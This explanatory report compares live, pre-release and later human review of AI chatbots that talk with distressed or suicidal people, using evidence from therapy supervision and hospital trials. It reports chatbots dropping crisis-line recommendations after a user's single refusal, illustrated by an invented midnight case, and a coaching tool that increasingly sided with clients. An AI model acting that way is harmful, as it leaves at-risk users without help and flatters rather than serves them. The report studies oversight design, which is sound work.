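# Live human oversight or later review of AI systems that talk with vulnerable people

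## What it means to oversee a conversation live, before release or afterwards

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person supervises what the system does and has some power to change it. When a chatbot talks with someone who is ill, distressed or suicidal, the overseer can follow the conversation live, approve messages before the user sees them, or read the transcript afterwards. Such conversations are already common. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have used AI chatbots for psychological support.

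In an invented case, a woman who has just lost her job tells a chatbot at 11:40 at night that she has been thinking about ending her life. The chatbot responds kindly, gives her the number of a crisis line and asks whether she is safe. She replies that she can't face talking to a stranger and would rather stay in the chat. At 11:43 the chatbot says that this is fine and that it will keep her company, then asks what happened at work. It does not mention the crisis line again before she says goodnight at 12:15.

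Real chatbots often behave this way. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation contained a recommendation to seek outside help, but 8 of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal at least half the time. The researchers think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they also say that nobody has tested which kind of persistence gets people to seek help. Two competent overseers could therefore disagree about whether the 11:43 message was an error. This example assumes that it was.

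Someone watching live at 11:43 can break in, bring a clinician into the chat, or ask the woman why calling the crisis line feels impossible. In the tests, only 173 of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help asked about barriers to getting it. If the chatbot's messages wait for approval, the overseer can rewrite the one that drops the crisis line before the woman reads it. An overseer who opens the transcript at ten the next morning, when she has already had the message for ten hours, can phone her if the service knows who she is, and can report the pattern to the people who run the chatbot.

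### Why slow review can still prevent harm

In this report, live oversight means that a person follows the conversation as it happens and can step in before it ends. Review before release means that a message or piece of advice reaches the user only after a person approves it, however long that takes. Later review means that a person reads or watches the conversation after the messages have reached the user.

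The forms of oversight differ in more than speed. A reviewer can hold a draft for six hours and still prevent all the harm it would have done, because it has not been sent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) likewise classifies oversight by whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, and calls periodic review of held outputs "synchronous with latency". It also distinguishes a gate, where nothing is sent until a person approves it, from a switch, where the system continues unless a person vetoes it. If the overseer falls asleep, messages wait behind a gate but all go out under a switch.

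Hospitals offer a rough parallel. In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), a study of 4,031 admissions at two hospitals, staff intercepted 48% of the errors doctors made in ordering drugs and none of the errors made in giving them to patients. Someone may catch a wrong order during transcription or dispensing, but no later step remains for catching an error made in giving the drug.

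Reviewing messages before release delays the chatbot's replies. A held message cannot hurt the woman in the example, but she was in danger before the chatbot wrote anything, and she remains in danger while the draft waits for review. Holding messages therefore suits advice that can wait, such as a proposed diagnosis, much better than it suits a midnight conversation with someone in danger.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for when oversight happens, so a reader who compares results by label alone will group opposite arrangements together. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses "asynchronous oversight" for a system whose medical advice needs a doctor's approval before release. Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" for periodic checks after the event.

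### What oversight is for

Whether the ten o'clock reader has come too late depends on the purpose of the reading. People usually have interception in mind, which means stopping or correcting an error before it causes harm. Rescue means getting help to someone in danger, whether or not the chatbot did anything wrong. Repair means telling the user what was wrong after an error has reached them, and putting it right. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Boston clinic were to repair errors this way after watching an AI's chats live.

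Improvement means changing the system, or teaching the trainee, so that the mistake does not recur in later conversations. Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for what the user was told, which is why Vedadi and colleagues leave the final clinical decision with a physician. Reassurance concerns the user's experience. A frightened person may feel safer knowing that someone is present or will read the conversation the next day, but knowing this may also make some people say less.

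Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main objective. They argue that an overseer can achieve it only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. That account closely fits interception and rescue, but clinical supervision has always had broader aims. *A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers*, which concerns care by non-specialists, lists its traditional functions as normative (keeping to protocols and ethical rules), formative (building skill) and restorative (looking after the worker's well-being). A weekly meeting can serve all three functions even if it doesn't intercept any errors.

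### The harm window and the arithmetic of interception

The harm window is the time between an error or sign of danger and the harm that follows if nobody acts. Its length varies widely. A patient who gets bad advice about a repeat prescription may not act on it for a week, and a chatbot that goes along with a delusion may harm the user over months.

The time between thinking of suicide and attempting it can be very short. For *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009), researchers interviewed 82 patients within three days of a suicide attempt, and 39 (47.6%) put the time between the first current thought of suicide and the attempt at ten minutes or less. *When?*, a page from Means Matter, a Harvard suicide-prevention project, reports a 2001 study of people who nearly died in an attempt, in which 24% said that less than five minutes had passed between decision and act, and another 47%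 said an hour or less. These figures rely on survivors' recollections and count from a thought or a decision, which may not coincide with anything a chatbot wrote. In *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (2025), Beezhold, Porter and colleagues conclude that a clinician would have to discover the decision within this gap, which is often impossible. However, 63 of the 82 patients in the 2009 study reported some contact with another person during the suicidal process. The relevant case for an overseer is a person who is typing to the chatbot during that process.

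A working formula puts the harm window together with the other things that decide whether oversight catches an error:

share of errors intercepted = coverage × chance of noticing × chance that action arrives within the harm window

Coverage is the share of conversations that a person sees. The chance of noticing applies only to errors in those conversations, and the last factor applies only to errors that the overseer has noticed.

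Suppose one service has enough staff to watch 10% of its conversations live. Its overseers notice 80% of the errors in those conversations and act in time on 90% of the ones they notice, so they intercept 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 7.2% of all errors. At another service, staff read every conversation the next day. They also notice 80% of the errors but can act in time on only 30% of those, so they intercept 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%, more than three times the first service's share. The first service would have to watch a third of its conversations live to match that.

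The order depends on the harm window. Noticing is equal on both sides and cancels out, so next-day review stays ahead as long as more than 9% of the errors it notices (0.10 × 0.90) are still open the next day. Shorter windows hurt live oversight too, since an overseer needs some minutes to understand a conversation and do something about it. Keeping coverage and noticing as they were, and inventing the rest:

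| Typical harm window | Live: in time | Live: intercepted | Next day: in time | Next day: intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 50% | 4% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Mixed, as above | 90% | 7.2% | 30% | 24% |
| Weeks | 100% | 8% | 95% | 76% |

Live oversight does best in the top row but still misses 96 of every 100 errors. Faster reviewers could not catch more than 8% of errors, because they watch only one conversation in ten. If every message instead waits for review before release, coverage and timeliness are both complete for errors in the messages, and the same reviewers would intercept 80% of them. This assumes they stay as alert on the five-hundredth message as on the first, which is doubtful.

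Errors are concentrated in some conversations, although the formula assumes they are spread evenly, so a service that can guess where they are can catch far more of them with the same staff. Scult and colleagues describe an AI coaching tool that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. Human reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that an automated evaluator had flagged as in unflagged ones. If the live overseers in the example watched a flagged 10% of conversations in which errors were four times as common as elsewhere, those conversations would contain about 31% of all errors. The overseers would intercept about 22% of all errors, nearly level with next-day review of every conversation. This would work only if the evaluator flagged conversations while they were still in progress.

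The formula leaves out false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless cues, and anyone who lowers the threshold to catch more errors will also stop more conversations that were going well. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the tool's safety system raised false alarms for users with panic-like symptoms, interrupting their conversations and sending them to crisis resources they did not need.

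### What else changes when the timing changes

Few real comparisons of live and later oversight vary timing alone. The most common other difference is where the overseer's information comes from. A live supervisor sees the session, whereas a supervisor who meets the trainee later often relies on the trainee's account. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which about 44% of trainee therapists had withheld clinical mistakes, including incomplete risk assessments, from their supervisors. Honest accounts can also be inaccurate. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 therapists' ratings of their own use of technique with observers' ratings of the same 165 recorded sessions. The ratings agreed well on which sessions had more of it, but in one-to-one sessions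 the therapists tended to overestimate how much they had done. If live supervision works better than a later meeting, the reason may therefore be direct observation, which a recording would have provided just as well.

Live and later oversight also differ in how much the overseer sees and whether they can interrupt. A supervisor behind a one-way mirror sees the whole of one session, while a later reviewer may sample ten minutes from each of six. Sterz and colleagues insist that someone who only observes cannot mitigate a risk, and someone who watches live but cannot stop the conversation is only reviewing it sooner. Live overseers may also have stop criteria, which are conditions set in advance under which they must interrupt. A clear rule like this could improve overseers' decisions whether they work live or later.

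Live oversight and later review also differ in how much attention each conversation gets. Live oversight usually gives one conversation an hour of one person's time, which later review seldom does. But sitting in front of a live screen does not guarantee attention. Scult and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests how quickly alertness can fade. Participants working with an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The counts are small, but a person overseeing a chatbot that is right nearly all the time is in the second situation for most of the shift.

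### Why clinical supervision counts as evidence

Medicine and psychotherapy have long had to decide when a senior person should be present while a junior one talks to a patient, and both have written rules for this. ACGME's *Guide to the Common Program Requirements* (2025), from the body that accredits US residency programmes, classifies supervision largely by timing. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is present for the key portions of the encounter or monitors it remotely as it happens. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is not watching but is immediately available. "Oversight", in the guide's terms, is feedback after the care is over. New residents must start under direct supervision and show they are ready before they move to less. Trials have also compared live and delayed supervision of trainee therapists, but research on chatbots largely lacks such trials.

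A reviewer who was not present misses much less with a chatbot than with a trainee, because a trainee can hide a mistake, while a chatbot leaves a complete transcript. But a trainee learns from being corrected, whereas a chatbot that an overseer corrects in one conversation may repeat the mistake with another user a minute later unless somebody changes its instructions or retrains it.

A change made after later review reaches every user at once. Grow Therapy's reviewers noticed that the coach increasingly sided with clients when they described quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to how much past conversation the model kept in memory, reduced that amount for all users, and measured an improvement. Five authors reported this result, and three of them work for the company. A supervisor of human therapists cannot correct a habit across the whole profession at once. The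 interception formula omits the benefit of such fixes because it counts only errors in the conversations under review, not those a fix prevents afterwards.

Reviewing conversations afterwards helps only if someone changes the system in response. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of a statistics chatbot that 159 students were using. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so it went into the system only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

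## Therapy trainees coached during the session or after it

In several trials, researchers randomly assigned psychotherapy trainees to get coaching during a session or feedback afterwards. Most of the trials below involve cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The researchers mainly measured the trainee's skill and the therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks), and less often the client's symptoms. The results are therefore better evidence on whether supervision improves therapy than on whether it catches serious mistakes, since a supervisor could stop one serious mistake in a year of sessions and hardly change a trainee's average score.

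### How a supervisor coaches a session in progress

In traditional live supervision, the supervisor sits behind a one-way mirror and phones the therapy room with suggestions. The trainee takes the call, then returns to the client. Some supervisors instead call a consultation break, in which the trainee leaves the room for a few minutes to discuss the session. Family therapy accounts for 59% of the 138 publications that Maaß, Kühne and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*.

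An earpiece lets the supervisor speak without stopping the session, but the trainee has to listen to two people at once. Written prompts are easier to ignore until a good moment. In "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, the supervisor watches through a webcam and types short messages, which appear on a screen that only the trainee can see. Johnson and Moro, in *Tablet assisted live supervision*, describe a tablet version that also suits supervisors working remotely.

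These channels give the supervisor different amounts of control. A phone call interrupts the session whether or not the trainee wants it to. A line of text on a monitor works only if the trainee reads it, agrees with it and finds a way to use it. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer be able to change what happens. By that standard, a supervisor who types prompts has only indirect power, although most trainees presumably do what a senior colleague suggests.

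In delayed video-based supervision, the trainee records sessions and the supervisor watches parts of them later. *Acceptance and Efficacy of Live Supervision*, Goethe University's public registration of a trial that compared this method with live supervision, describes 50-minute meetings in which supervisor and trainee review selected parts of the recordings and discuss the case. With either method, the supervisor sees the therapist at work, so trainees' unreliable accounts don't distort the comparison, although the live supervisor usually sees more of each session.

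Live supervision also takes more of the supervisor's time. Sarıkaya (2024), who asked seven master's students in Türkiye about live observation with consultation breaks, notes that this is why supervisors seldom use live observation.

### Twenty-three trainees and 42 patients

The registered trial comes closest in this literature to testing the timing of supervision in real therapy. In *The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence*, Weck, Jakob and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 23 psychotherapy trainees to live (bug-in-the-eye) or delayed video-based supervision. The trainees treated 42 patients with 25 sessions of CBT each, 19 patients under live supervision and 23 under delayed supervision. Two independent raters, who did not know which group each treatment belonged to, scored the alliance and the therapist's competence on 195 videotapes.

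The raters scored the treatments under live supervision significantly higher on both alliance and competence. But when Weck and colleagues controlled for first-session scores, the difference disappeared. Patients' outcomes did not differ either.

The first-session result matters because randomisation does not reliably balance small groups. With 11 therapists in one group and 12 in the other, a few unusually warm or skilful people could easily end up in the same group and score better throughout the treatment whatever their supervisor did. The adjustment could also have removed some real benefit if supervisors were already sending useful prompts in the first session. Weck and colleagues still warn that differences between the therapists before treatment might explain the whole advantage.

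The 195 tapes do not solve this problem. There are between four and five tapes per patient, and most therapists treated about two patients. More tapes of the same therapist describe that therapist more precisely, but they cannot show how live supervision would work for therapists who were not in the trial.

The registration shows two further limits. Both groups of trainees were to receive twelve supervision sessions, which is a strength, but the live group was to receive eight live and four delayed, while the other group's were all delayed. The study therefore compared a mixture of live and delayed supervision with delayed supervision alone. The researchers also planned 26 therapy sessions per patient, so a live supervisor would have been present for at most eight of them, fewer than a third. Coverage, as used in the interception formula, was therefore low even in the live group.

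The trial also excluded patients with suicidal tendencies, addictions, acute schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. This was an understandable precaution in a study of trainees, but it removed the patients for whom a supervisor's immediate help could matter most. With the remaining patients, a clumsy question will usually do little harm in the few days before a supervision meeting. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about emergencies. Crisis lines are a better source, since supervisors there deal with suicidal callers during the shift.

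Probst, Jakob and colleagues (2018) published a second analysis of the same trial, *Patients' and therapists' experiences of general change mechanisms*, using questionnaires that patients and therapists had filled in after every session. They looked at the alliance and three other aspects of the session: how patient and therapist got on, what the patient experienced inwardly, and "problem actuation", which means getting the patient to experience their problems and the attached feelings during the session. Patients' ratings of all four changed similarly in the two groups. Therapists' ratings did too, except that those under live supervision reported a larger increase in problem actuation.

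Probst and colleagues suggest that live prompts may encourage therapists to approach painful material. That is plausible, since a nervous trainee may well avoid a difficult feeling unless a supervisor prompts them to stay with it. However, the suggestion rests on one significant result among eight comparisons. If the eight were independent and live supervision made no difference to any of them, at least one would still be significant about a third of the time. The therapists also knew which kind of supervision they received, and their patients did not report the same change.

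### Counsellors with an earpiece

A larger trial tested live coaching of drug treatment counsellors in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change (Smith, Carpenter and colleagues, *Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing*, 2012). After 97 counsellors attended a two-day workshop, the researchers randomly assigned 32 to live supervision, 32 to supervision based on tapes and 33 to no further training.

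Both supervised groups had five weekly sessions in which they practised with actors. In the live group, the supervisor listened by telephone from another location and spoke to the counsellor through an earpiece, sometimes demonstrating what to say. Smith and colleagues designed it this way partly because feedback on tapes comes late and counsellors who choose their own tapes may send the sessions that went well. Using actors for both groups probably removed much of this selection problem, which makes the comparison a better test of timing.

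The researchers judged success by rating sessions with real clients before the workshop and 1, 8 and 20 weeks after it, not by how well the counsellors did with an earpiece in. Compared with counsellors who had attended only the workshop, those who had received live supervision scored 1.01 standard deviations higher on the general spirit of the method and 0.74 higher on empathy. They also did fewer things that go against the method.

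Live and tape-based supervision each did better on one measure. Live supervision did more to raise the ratio of reflections to questions. In a reflection, the counsellor offers back what the client has said. Tape-based supervision did more to increase complex reflections, which add a meaning or feeling that the client has implied but not stated. This may be because an instruction like "Reflect that, don't ask" is easy to give and follow during a session, while working out what a client has implied is easier with the tape paused.

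Later reviews have simplified these mixed results in opposite ways. The systematic review *Empirical research in clinical supervision* lists live supervision as better than tape-based supervision on overall integrity and skill, except on complex reflections. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, report no difference between the two. In their own summary, Smith and colleagues claim that live supervision had an advantage in spirit and empathy over the workshop alone, but not over tapes. The fairest reading is that live supervision worked better than no supervision and about as well as tapes, though the two had different strengths.

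Smith and colleagues thought that a longer period of supervision combining live and tape-based methods might bring more counsellors to a high standard, but that someone would first have to reduce the cost and time involved. How well a method works may also depend on the learner. *Old Dogs and New Skills* (Carpenter, Cheng and colleagues, 2012), a related analysis, found that tape-based supervision was more effective at building some skills among clinicians with a graduate degree.

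### Students rated while the supervisor was helping

The largest effects come from an experiment that measured something different. Maaß, Kühne, Ay-Bryson and colleagues at the University of Potsdam (2023) asked 69 psychology students to begin a CBT session with an actor playing the patient. All the students then repeated the task, and a licensed psychotherapist coached about half of them, chosen at random, while they did it. Observers rated the coached students' skills as at least 0.91 standard deviations better, a large difference.

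The comparison group in this experiment practised without any feedback. The experiment therefore shows what live coaching adds to a second attempt, but it doesn't show whether the same therapist could have achieved as much by talking to the student between the two attempts. The ratings also come from the coached session, so they describe the joint performance of a student and an experienced therapist. A student who repeats a good suggestion will look skilful whether or not they could have thought of it. The ratings don't show whether such skill lasts once the supervisor stops helping.

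For some purposes, though, the joint performance of trainee and supervisor is what matters. The patient in a coached session benefits from the supervisor's suggestions immediately, even if the trainee has forgotten them by the following week. A chatbot user would likewise benefit immediately from an overseer's corrections during the conversation. As a test of joint performance, the experiment is among the better evidence that live help improves the session in which it happens, at least with inexperienced students and an actor playing the patient who was never in danger.

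The students' confidence and their ratings of their own skill improved no more with live supervision than with practice alone. This need not count against the coaching, because trainees judge their own performance poorly. Wain, Kutner and colleagues (2015), in a study from the same research programme as the trial of drug counsellors, warn that clinicians who feel they understand motivational interviewing are not necessarily good at it.

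*Was lernen Studierende in Rollenspielen...?* (Räuchle, Zacharias and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews from a similar role-play experiment at Potsdam. Supervisors gave an average of 15.6 live prompts per student, 42% of them praise and 58% correction. Most of the corrections were about conducting the conversation or using the techniques that the task called for, and only 5% concerned the relationship with the patient. When asked what they had learned about basic therapeutic skills, students with and without live supervision gave similar answers.

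### Supervision of any kind against live supervision in particular

A 2022 review by Maaß and colleagues found that 87% of publications on live supervision viewed it positively, although 55% of the publications were not empirical. Only eight were randomised trials, with 339 participants in total. In these trials, live supervision was superior to no supervision in 78% of comparisons, but superior to delayed supervision in only 13%.

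Some of the enthusiasm for live supervision comes from treating these two comparisons as one. Smith and colleagues' strongest results came from comparing it with a workshop, and the advantage in Weck and colleagues' trial did not hold after adjustment for the first session. Yet *Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training* cites both trials, among others, for the claim that live supervision works better than approaches that engage less directly with what happens in a session.

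The 13% is also weak evidence that live supervision has no benefit. It measures how often a difference reached statistical significance, and small trials often miss real differences. The eight trials averaged about 42 participants. If live supervision were better by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount, a trial with 21 people in each of two groups would find a significant advantage only about 16% of the time. A rate of 13% is therefore compatible with a modest benefit as well as with none.

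Pooling the sizes of the differences makes better use of small trials than counting significant results. Schreyer and colleagues did this in November 2025, in what they describe as the first meta-analysis of how effective psychotherapy supervision is. They found 32 eligible studies and could pool 13. Their measure, Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

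| Outcome | Supervision against none | One form of supervision against another |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.95 [0.14, 1.76] | 0.12 [−0.54, 0.78] |
| Therapeutic alliance | 1.12 [0.21, 2.03] | 0.05 [−0.76, 0.85] |

The left-hand column is fairly good evidence that having a supervisor helps. The estimates on the right are close to zero, but their intervals are wide enough to include a large advantage or a substantial disadvantage. Each is based on only four comparisons. They also don't isolate timing, because some trials compared video with verbal reports, or one style of supervision with another. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for either competence or the alliance.

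Schreyer and colleagues note that two pooled trials whose results favoured the comparison group gave university students only one or two supervision sessions, and that the comparison group in each also received active supervision. When they left out every trial with fewer than three sessions, the overall estimate for competence rose from 0.47 to 0.74. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome they pooled. One possibility they raise is that once supervision has certain basic features, changing its format makes little further difference. If so, the next step is to identify those features, and direct observation is an obvious candidate.

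### Written feedback after the session

Later review can improve a therapist's work without live contact. *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* (Weck, Junga and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 67 trainees treated 114 patients with major depression over 20 sessions of CBT. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to receive feedback on their competence or no feedback. Independent raters found that competence rose significantly more in the feedback group.

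The feedback procedure in *Effects of Competence Feedback on Psychotherapy Trainees' Self-Perceived Competence* (Weck, Junga and colleagues, 2023) was simple enough for a service to copy. Licensed psychotherapists watched videotapes of sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 and wrote a report on each. They used a scale of 14 skills, such as setting an agenda, reviewing homework and choosing suitable strategies. A tick marked a strength, an exclamation mark marked room to improve, and from the second report onwards a smiley marked progress. The written comments were specific. In one, the reviewer advised a trainee to cut short a patient's complaints about her mother to leave time to discuss the homework properly.

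Trainees in both groups also had ordinary supervision after every fourth session, so the reports improved competence beyond what supervision alone achieved. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the idea of a plateau. Regularly observing trainees against a fixed list of skills may add something that an ordinary supervision meeting lacks. No group got the same feedback live, so the trial cannot show whether the reports would have worked better as prompts during the session.

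Better-rated therapy did not lead to better results for patients. Depression fell in both groups, with no evidence that it fell more among patients whose therapists got the reports, and the alliance improved equally in both. This may be partly because raters' scores of therapist competence are only weakly related to patients' outcomes. Weck and colleagues cite research in which such scores explained 3% of the variation in therapy outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, raising a therapist's competence by one standard deviation would improve patients' outcomes by only 0.17 standard deviations.

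This weakens any argument that infers benefit to patients from trainees' skill. The estimated difference in competence between one form of supervision and another was 0.12. On the same generous assumption, that would change patients' outcomes by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. If live supervision has an important effect on patients, it more likely comes from something an average competence score does not measure, such as a supervisor spotting a danger the trainee has missed.

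### Being watched during therapy

Clients mostly seem to accept live supervision. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* summarises Locke's survey of 108 clients, who felt comfortable with it. Those who found it helpful and unintrusive were more satisfied with their therapy. Jakob and colleagues ran two small studies of bug-in-the-eye supervision, one using questionnaires and the other interviews. The people involved generally welcomed it and thought it useful.

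These clients had agreed to the arrangement and attended treatment. People who dislike being watched from behind a mirror may have refused or gone elsewhere, and a survey of those who stayed would miss them. The reports from Probst and colleagues' patients are more useful because they come from a randomised comparison, and they suggest that live prompts did not spoil the session. But a camera recorded the patients in both groups, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have spoken more freely if nobody would ever watch the session. The answer matters for people who confide in a chatbot because it is not human.

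The burden on the therapist is clearer. Trainees in Jakob and colleagues' studies reported split attention, stress and anxiety at the beginning. They have to follow the client while reading a message and deciding whether to act on it, and they know a supervisor will see what they do. Still, 85% of the responses in the Potsdam interviews favoured using live supervision in psychology degrees. Another 10% favoured it only for role-play, where trainees could make their first attempts at dividing their attention without affecting real clients.

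A chatbot does not get nervous when someone watches it, so live oversight of an AI system would avoid this problem, though it might still affect the client.

### What happened to the clients

No trial here shows that clients do better when a supervisor coaches their therapist live than when the supervisor gives feedback later. Of the studies described above, only the one by Weck and colleagues compared the two formats and followed real patients, and it found no difference in outcomes. The evidence that supervision of any kind helps patients is also weak. Across nine comparisons, Schreyer and colleagues estimate its effect on symptoms at −0.24 (negative means fewer symptoms), with an interval from −0.48 to 0.00, which they treat as not significant.

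Maaß and colleagues conclude in their 2022 review that live supervision is "probably as effective as" delayed supervision. That is a reasonable guess, but showing that two methods are equivalent takes more than failing to find a significant difference. Researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. With 19 patients in one group and 23 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. Even if both groups had finished with identical average symptoms, live supervision could have been better or worse by more than twice the estimated benefit of any supervision.

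A trial would need roughly 300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the formats are equivalent to within 0.24 standard deviations. That margin is lenient, because one format could lose the entire estimated benefit of supervision and still count as equivalent. Halving the margin would require about 1,200 patients per group. All these figures treat patients as independent, but patients who share a therapist tend to have similar outcomes, so a real trial would need more patients and many more than 23 therapists.

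Experiments with students are cheaper, and the Potsdam group has since run the comparison that its 2023 experiment left out. The publication list on the University of Potsdam's *Klara Eisert* page includes a 2025 randomised trial of live versus delayed supervision with psychology students. Such a trial can separate the effect of feedback's timing from the benefit of having any feedback, but it cannot show which format helps clients more, because an actor playing a client has no symptoms to improve.

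Average symptoms may also fail to show the value of live oversight. Slade, Lambert and colleagues (2008) put the share of clients who get worse during treatment at 5–10% in *Improving psychotherapy outcome*, a study of immediate and delayed feedback on clients' progress. At that rate, between two and four of Weck and colleagues' 42 patients would have got worse. If live supervisors had prevented half of those cases, the trial would have had almost no chance of detecting the effect. The trial had also excluded suicidal patients, for whom prevention would have mattered most.

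## Senior doctors present on hospital rounds and at night

The therapy trials provide little evidence about emergencies. A mistake in a hospital can kill a patient the same night, and researchers have compared errors and deaths there under different kinds of supervision.

In a US teaching hospital, residents make many of the decisions and provide much of the care. They are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, and those in their first year are called interns. An attending physician, who has finished training, has final responsibility for the patient but cannot be with every resident at once. The attending may supervise in the room, be on call, or check the work later, and many patients' care involves all three kinds of supervision.

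When a senior doctor is on call, someone else has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious enough and call them. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) requires every training programme to set guidelines for when a resident must contact the supervising doctor, so the decision isn't left entirely to the resident's judgement.

### Attendings on morning rounds

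Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston to test whether closer supervision made patients safer. Twenty-two attending physicians each provided two weeks of standard supervision and two weeks of increased supervision, in random order. The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. Because every attending worked under both conditions, an unusually careful doctor would affect both sides of the comparison.

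Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents on work rounds, the morning visits to patients already in the team's care. Under standard supervision, the residents did these rounds alone and discussed the patients with the attending later in the day, according to PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019). The attending saw new patients with the team under both arrangements.

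The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2017), describes how the researchers counted errors. Five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs, and asked ward nurses about problems. Four doctors who did not know which kind of supervision applied then classified each incident. An error meant a preventable injury or a near miss.

| Result | Standard supervision | Attending on rounds |
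|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days (95% confidence interval) | 107.6 (85.8–133.7) | 91.1 (76.9–104.0) |
| Minutes discussing established patients | 202 | 202 |
| Minutes interns spoke | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care favourably | 80% | 100% |

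The difference in errors was not statistically significant (P = .21). Finn said in Physician's Weekly's *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision* that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either. The differences in how much interns spoke and in all the survey answers were significant. Interns spoke less and felt less independent with the attending there, which may affect their later skill.

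The attendings thought care was better when they joined the rounds. All 20 who answered rated it favourably, compared with 16 of 20 for the weeks when they stayed away. They may have been right, but unlike the doctors who classified the errors, they knew which weeks they had attended. A service's live overseers are likely to say that their presence helps if asked.

### Whether the trial shows that presence makes no difference

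The data don't support a claim as general and definite as Healio's 2018 headline, *Increased physician supervision does not reduce medical errors*. The error rate was about 15% lower with the attending on rounds. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals, treating the two rates as independent, gives a range from a 35% reduction to an 11% increase. The researchers would have needed about five times as many patient-days for an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 15%.

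A reduction of that size might be worthwhile, depending on how serious the errors are. On a team with 15 patients, it would mean about one fewer error every four days, and each error avoided would take 13 or 14 hours of an attending's time on rounds. The error total doesn't distinguish near misses from injuries.

Counting near misses also makes the total a poor measure of how often attendings catch errors before they harm patients. If a resident orders the wrong dose and the attending notices before the nurse gives it, the patient is not injured, but the incident can still count as a near miss. The attending clearly lowers the total only by preventing the error or by correcting it before it enters the records. Separate rates for injuries and near misses would be more informative.

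Physician's Weekly notes that in the weeks of standard supervision, attendings also examined established patients themselves, as well as discussing them. A senior doctor could therefore notice a poor morning decision the same day. For many errors on a general ward, such as continuing a drug that the patient no longer needs, a few hours' delay in correcting them does little harm. Under both arrangements, attendings were directly involved in decisions about new patients, whom the team knows least. The trial therefore compared having a senior doctor present with having one check later in the day, for patients whom a senior doctor had already seen.

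Joining the rounds also covered only a small part of the day, because discussing the established patients took about three hours and twenty minutes. An attending who left after rounds would not learn of a mistaken order made at four in the afternoon until somebody raised it.

Ciarkowski, in *Increasing inpatient attending supervision does not decrease medical errors*, adds that the trial took place at one hospital whose training programme emphasises residents' autonomy. Residents there may be unusually good at working alone, and weaker residents might benefit more from having the attending present.

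### A specialist in the unit all night

Intensive care is a harder test because its patients can deteriorate within minutes. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned whole weeks at a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia to one of two night arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist (a senior specialist in intensive care) stayed in the hospital from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, the daytime intensivists went home and took phone calls. Residents staffed the unit every night.

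The trial included 1,598 patients. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner when an intensivist was there at night. Their rate of discharge was 0.98 times that of patients without a night intensivist (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09). Deaths in the unit were 19% with the intensivist present and 18% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Kerlin and colleagues also found no significant benefit for the groups they expected to benefit most, including patients who arrived at night, those who were most severely ill and those who arrived when the residents were least experienced.

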